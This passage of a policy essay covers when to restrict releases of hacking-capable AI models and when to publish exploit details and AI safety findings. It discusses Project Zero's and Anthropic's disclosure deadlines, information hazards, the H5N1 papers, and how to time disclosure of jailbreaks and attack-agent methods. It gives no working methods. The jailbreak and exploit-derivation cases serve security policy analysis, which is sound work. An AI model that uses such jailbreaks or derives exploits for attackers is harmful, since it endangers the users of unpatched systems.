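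Even defenders in favoured countries can run into the safeguards on the public version, as Hugging Face did when it was under attack. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to solve this problem by letting Anthropic block suspicious requests more aggressively without cutting off people who are securing their own software. But it only helps those who apply in advance, and a small company that has just discovered its first break-in probably hasn't applied. This problem lasts as long as the vetting does, so permanent vetting needs a stronger justification than a delay of a few months.

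### What can end the window early?

Theft of the weights would give the thief the model's full capability at once, without safeguards, and the developer might not notice. A longer delay before general release leaves more time for such a theft. The NSA's EternalBlue exploit, for example, leaked after the agency had used it for more than five years. But a theft would not necessarily help novices, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret. Less skilled attackers might gain nothing until somebody leaked it.

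Admitting more partners to a programme like Glasswing is safer than sharing the weights with even a few trusted companies, because partners can use the model without getting a copy of its weights. An attacker might steal a partner's log-in and use the model for a while, but the developer can close the account.

Fixes can also help attackers, since a model can work back from a patch to an exploit. Ament and colleagues point out that this applies to fixes from Glasswing and from Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. In the invented example, makers have released fixes for 48% of the exposure, but users have installed only enough of them to remove 34%. The remaining 14% is on systems whose owners have not installed a public fix, and these may be in more danger than before because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw.

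Finding flaws early therefore helps most if the fixes also come out early, while few attackers can analyse them. In Mosk's data, the Glasswing firms' disclosures were still rising in June, when they exceeded four times their 2025 average, so many fixes came out in the second half of the window. Only five of the flaws disclosed after the launch were first exploited in the 90 days after disclosure. That is too few to tell whether attackers had become faster, and the count mostly reflects the period before attackers had GLM-5.3.

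A single developer also can't preserve defenders' head start if others release similar models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the objection that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public even though it equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. The two were close on some tests, but GPT-5.5 was well behind on ExploitBench, and its safeguards meant that an attacker needed a jailbreak to use its full ability. Its release therefore reduced the head start but didn't end it.

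Open weights are a more serious problem because no safeguard can hold back their users for long. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 came out in June, while the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GLM-5.2 was too weak to end defenders' head start, but GLM-5.3 followed about ten weeks later. Once anyone can download a comparable model, restricting the original no longer gives defenders extra time. The restriction mainly keeps a useful tool from unvetted defenders, although safeguards may still stop attackers who can't run or pay for the open model.

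## When should exploit details and AI safety research be published?

Researchers can share a finding with a few people before releasing it to everyone else, just as developers can with a model. In software security, they usually do this through coordinated disclosure, which starts with a private report to the software's maker. Google and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November 2026 because AI had made flaws harder to keep secret. AI researchers have adopted these practices for their own findings, including some flaws that nobody can fix.

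### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The best-known timetable comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's own. From 2021 it followed a rule called 90+30, which Project Zero's *90+30 policy* describes in four steps:

1. Project Zero privately sent the maker a technical description of the flaw.
2. The maker had 90 days to release a patch, or up to 104 if it asked for an extension and could finish within that time.
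3. If the patch came out on time, Project Zero waited another 30 days so that users could install it.
4. Project Zero then published the details. If the maker missed the deadline, it published them at once.

If a maker released its patch on day 47, the details would be published 30 days later, on day 77. The deadline was seven days instead of 90 for a flaw that attackers were already using.

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let software makers decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). Under Project Zero's deadlines, makers had fixed 95.5% of the flaws in time as of July 2025. There was no comparison group, so better update systems may explain part of the improvement.

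In July 2025, Project Zero added a step near the start of its process. Within about a week of each report, it would publish the names of the maker and the product and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that the aim was to shorten the delay before repairs reach users. For example, a chipmaker may repair its software long before the phone companies that use its chips pass the repair on. Those companies can learn from the public notice that a repair is coming.

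### How faster exploit-building affects each step

Reporting a flaw privately no longer keeps it secret for long. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) says that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Attackers with similar models can presumably do the same. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that separate searches increasingly find the same flaws, but gives no figures.

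The early public notice is riskier than it was in 2025, when Willis called it an alert and not a blueprint, because AI agents have since found a flaw from little more than a rumour, as mentioned earlier. But a notice adds little when the flaw is in the code iPhones use to open images, which attackers already know is worth searching.

AI can help a maker write a patch, but *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that in an emergency, testing and delivery usually take longer. A faulty update can leave a phone unable to start or to receive another update, so makers release updates gradually and watch for problems. Some can instead switch off a feature remotely, as Apple did with group FaceTime calls in 2019, when a flaw let callers eavesdrop.

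The 30-day wait after a patch has lost much of its value, since Xiao and colleagues' model needed only hours to derive an exploit from a patch. At the installation rate used earlier, users patch only about 31% of systems in 30 days. The wait still helps against attackers who lack a suitable model or can't run one. But it also keeps the details from defenders. Willis (2021) acknowledged that this makes it harder for them to decide which patches are urgent, check that a patch works and write detection rules.

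Publishing the details of an unfixed flaw has probably become more dangerous, because attackers who can neither find flaws nor build exploits on their own may be able to use a capable model to turn a published report into an exploit. Project Zero used to argue that publication hardly helped attackers, because its reports typically covered one part of an attack and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another flaw without help. That argument assumes that people who can build exploits can also find flaws, which may not be true of attackers who rely on a model.

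### The deadlines announced in November 2026

On 13 November, Project Zero replaced 90+30 with a rule it calls "Full X". It now publishes the details X days after reporting a vulnerability, whether or not a patch exists. X is now 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The table shows the number of days between report and publication.

| Maker releases a patch | 90+30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
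|---|---|---|---|---|
| On day 10 | 40 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| On day 47 | 77 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| On day 83 | 113 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Not at all | 90 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Under Full 90, a flaw's details are published on day 90, regardless of when the patch comes out. Users therefore have 80 days to install a patch released on day 10 before the details are public, but only seven days for one released on day 83. The old rule gave them 30 days in both cases. Under Full 30, the details of a flaw patched on day 47 would be public for 17 days before the patch.

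Project Zero also tried Full 90 in 2020, hoping that makers would finish early to give their users more time. Willis saw no significant change in how quickly makers worked. The 2026 version adds a schedule for shortening the deadline.

Makers will have to fix flaws much faster to meet the shorter deadline. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the team's reports for 2026 up to 3 November. Of the 84 reports at least 30 days old, makers had fixed 18 (21%) within 30 days. Of the 74 at least 60 days old, they had fixed 32 (43%) within 60 days. Many makers were probably working towards the 90-day deadline, so these shares should rise when it gets shorter. If they don't, most of the flaws will become public before a patch exists.

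Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline might lead them to fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones reported by others. They also warned that some companies might stop trying if they had no chance of meeting it. Silvanovich gives these concerns as reasons for shortening the deadline gradually.

Anthropic will shorten its 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Unlike Project Zero, it will still wait after a patch before publishing full technical details, but the wait will drop from 45 days to 30. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic allows a 14-day extension if a maker is making progress, and promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. Makers may doubt that Anthropic will enforce the new deadlines,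 because it did not always enforce the old one. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic has still not published some serious reports more than 90 days old. It is giving the makers in those cases another 30 days.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timetable. OpenAI usually publishes a flaw only with the software maker's consent, but may publish without it if the maker does not respond or attacks have begun. This is easier on volunteers who have many flaws to fix, but it removes most of the pressure on makers that Google's researchers adopted deadlines to create.

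People who find flaws also have their own interests. Ian McKellar, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), objected that Google benefits when its Project Zero team reduces confidence in competitors' products. He thought the team's credibility depended on holding Google to the same standard. Project Zero did disclose deadlines that Google's product teams had missed. On 3 November 2026, its public list showed six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of them concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

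### What carries over to AI?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. One of the graduates who recreated GPT-2 objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against applying the arguments for publishing software flaws to AI research. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Many kinds of AI misuse instead exploit social habits that a software update can't change, such as recognising people by their voices. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone.

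Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit to defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on whether a solution exists and how hard it is to spread. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone": they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves.

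Publication helps people who can use a result but couldn't have produced it themselves, and who they are depends on what researchers publish. An idea can help experts who had not quite reached it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could often rewrite it from a description, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model. AI tools now let less skilled people apply what they read, which makes publication more dangerous. They also let more people discover the same thing independently, which makes secrecy less useful.

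Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse for publishing that somebody else will soon publish the same result, because if all researchers reasoned this way, none would ever hold anything back. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. The paper dealt mostly with fake text and voices. Its argument applies better to open-weight models than to jailbreaks of hosted models (those that run on their developers' servers), because those jailbreaks are easier to fix than most software flaws.

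Leaving out the technical details does not remove every danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), used that term for risks that arise from spreading true information. Bostrom distinguished several types:

- **Data hazards** come from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Exploit code is another example.
- **Idea hazards** come from a general idea, even without details. The idea that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb was one.
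- **Attention hazards** come from pointing out something that is already available but that few people have noticed.

A paper that reports a result without the method avoids most of the data hazard, but attackers can still learn from it that the method exists. The PHP2Shell leak, for example, did not include the exploit, but it revealed to everyone that there was something to look for.

### The H5N1 papers

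In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might behave in people. H5N1 rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

In December 2011, a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the papers' general conclusions but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. The next month, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March, after seeing revised versions, the advisory board changed its position and voted to support publication, unanimously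 for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers were published by the end of June.

Supporters of publication wanted health officials to be able to watch for the same mutations in wild viruses. Opponents feared that someone would recreate the virus, by accident or on purpose. Nobody could have protected the world's population the way a software maker protects its users, because although candidate vaccines and antiviral drugs existed, producing and distributing enough of them would have taken many months.

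The proposal to publish results without methods also had a practical problem. Officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had good reason to see the details, but no system existed for deciding who could have them and keeping them from everyone else. By then, other researchers had also seen drafts or heard Fouchier speak about the work. A method is much easier to withhold before anyone outside the team knows about it.

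### How researchers report AI flaws

Someone who finds that many AI models give dangerous help may have to contact a dozen developers, some of which have no procedure for such reports, whereas a person who finds a flaw in a web browser usually knows whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed three remedies. Researchers would use a standard form for AI flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A shared system would send each report to everyone it might affect.

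Some developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI runs a bug-bounty programme for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws, such as text that lets an attacker take over someone else's AI agent. But SecurityBrief UK reports that the programme excludes at least some general methods of bypassing the company's content rules, so someone who finds an ordinary jailbreak may have to report it elsewhere.

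Flaws in hosted systems are also less likely to enter the public record. OpenAI generally does not assign CVE numbers to security flaws on its own servers, and it keeps reports confidential until it has fixed the flaw or reduced the risk enough. A CVE number does little for users who have no patch to install, but without one, outsiders find it harder to count a company's flaws or tell whether the same kind keeps recurring.

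Researchers who test dangerous capabilities often publish the scores but withhold the material most useful to attackers. Xiao and colleagues did not publish their exploits, and for Firefox they used only flaws whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days. Epoch AI published its Firefox study two days after Mozilla fixed the extra flaw that the model it tested had needed.

### Matching the choice to the finding

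Researchers can publish everything, publish results without the method, publish the method after a delay, or share the method only privately. These options differ in who they help and who they exclude.

| Choice | Who gains | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Researchers and defenders everywhere, and attackers who could not have found the method | Nobody |
| Results without the method | Customers and governments, who learn of the risk, and attackers skilled enough to work out the rest | Outside researchers who want to check the result |
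| Method after a delay | Developers who hear about it first, then everyone | Until publication, any developer that nobody thought to tell |
| Private sharing | The recipients, usually large companies and governments | Small companies, most researchers and the public |

For a jailbreak of one hosted model, it is usually best to delay publication until the developer has blocked it, which can happen within days or weeks. Publishing the method then gives little to people who can only copy it, while publishing it in full before the fix would help them most. Sharing it only in private would protect users just as well at first, but outsiders couldn't check the fix or learn from it. Others may rediscover the jailbreak within months, and similar ones often survive a fix, so even a delayed publication should leave out variants that still work.

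Whether to publish a finding about an open-weight model depends on what the finding adds. Users can often remove such a model's refusals anyway, so keeping another jailbreak secret achieves little. A method that makes the model much better at hacking is different, because delaying publication will not lead to a fix. Its finders might publish the results to warn defenders and influence decisions about the next release, but share the method only with people who can use it to prepare. Attackers may still discover the method independently before the finders publish anything.

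A general method that affects nearly every model is the hardest case, because delaying publication helps with hosted models but not with open-weight ones. The finders also have to tell many companies, any of which could leak the method. If ten companies each independently had a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%.

### The case against withholding

Project Zero generally declines to share its reports with third parties, even those that a flaw affects. Earlier embargoes led to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A company that buys access to a hosted model may not know that its supplier received a warning months ago.

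Secrecy also makes research harder to check. The AI hacking studies discussed earlier reached very different conclusions depending on the software they used, the help they gave the model and what they counted as success. Outsiders need to see these choices to question them, and they need the model itself to repeat a test. When a developer tests its own unreleased model and keeps the method secret, readers have to trust a company that may gain from making the model look safe or powerful.

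Withholding a method also benefits large laboratories, which have the resources to rediscover it and are likely to be on every list for sharing it privately. University groups may not be on any of these lists, so fewer independent researchers know enough to criticise the laboratories or to build defences for models the laboratories don't sell.

Secret fixes and private reports to governments also put little pressure on other developers. Since 11 September 2026, makers selling products in the European Union have had to report flaws that attackers are using. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). These reports help governments coordinate, but customers choosing between products learn nothing from them.

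Finally, people may take a lack of public attacks as evidence that a finding has stayed secret. Silvanovich gives this "false sense of secrecy" as one reason for ending the wait after a patch. Defenders may then delay protections against a method that attackers can already use.

These objections apply much more strongly to keeping a finding secret indefinitely than to delaying publication for a fixed period of a few weeks, because everyone can examine the work once the delay ends.

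### One finding, four choices

Suppose a small university team discovers a way of organising AI agents that doubles how often they complete simulated attacks on company networks. The method works on both hosted and downloaded models. Network owners could use it to test their defences, but it could also help criminals carry out attacks.

The following numbers are invented. Developers of hosted models need 20 days to learn to recognise and block the method. Someone else would discover and publish it after 120 days, or after 60 if they knew it existed. The team tells the developers on day 0, except under full publication.

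| Choice | Time open to misuse on hosted models | How much earlier misuse of downloaded models begins | When outsiders can examine the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication on day 0 | 20 days | 120 days | Day 0 |
| Results on day 0, without the method | None | 60 days | Day 60 |
| Everything after 45 days | None | 75 days | Day 45 |
| Private sharing only | None | None | Day 120 |

Telling developers privately is worth doing whatever the team decides next. Even if the team never publishes, developers who weren't told would face the method unprepared on day 120. A small developer that nobody told would still be exposed for 20 days after the method became public.

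The benefit of keeping a method secret for longer depends mostly on how soon others would find it. If others would find it after 50 days, publishing after 45 days would bring misuse of downloaded models forward by only five days. Longer secrecy would prevent almost no additional misuse, and outsiders would lose the chance to examine the work at a predictable time. If nobody else would find the method for two years, publishing after 45 days would bring misuse forward by 685 days, nearly as much as publishing at once.

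The team can't know this figure, and people who have just made a discovery may overestimate how original it is. The hundreds of modified versions of Artex suggest that many people are already trying to improve attack agents. Unless the method depends on something unusual, such as data that nobody else has, a delay of a month or two seems better than lasting secrecy. The team could announce a publication date at the same time as it tells the developers, and publish earlier if someone else publishes the method first.
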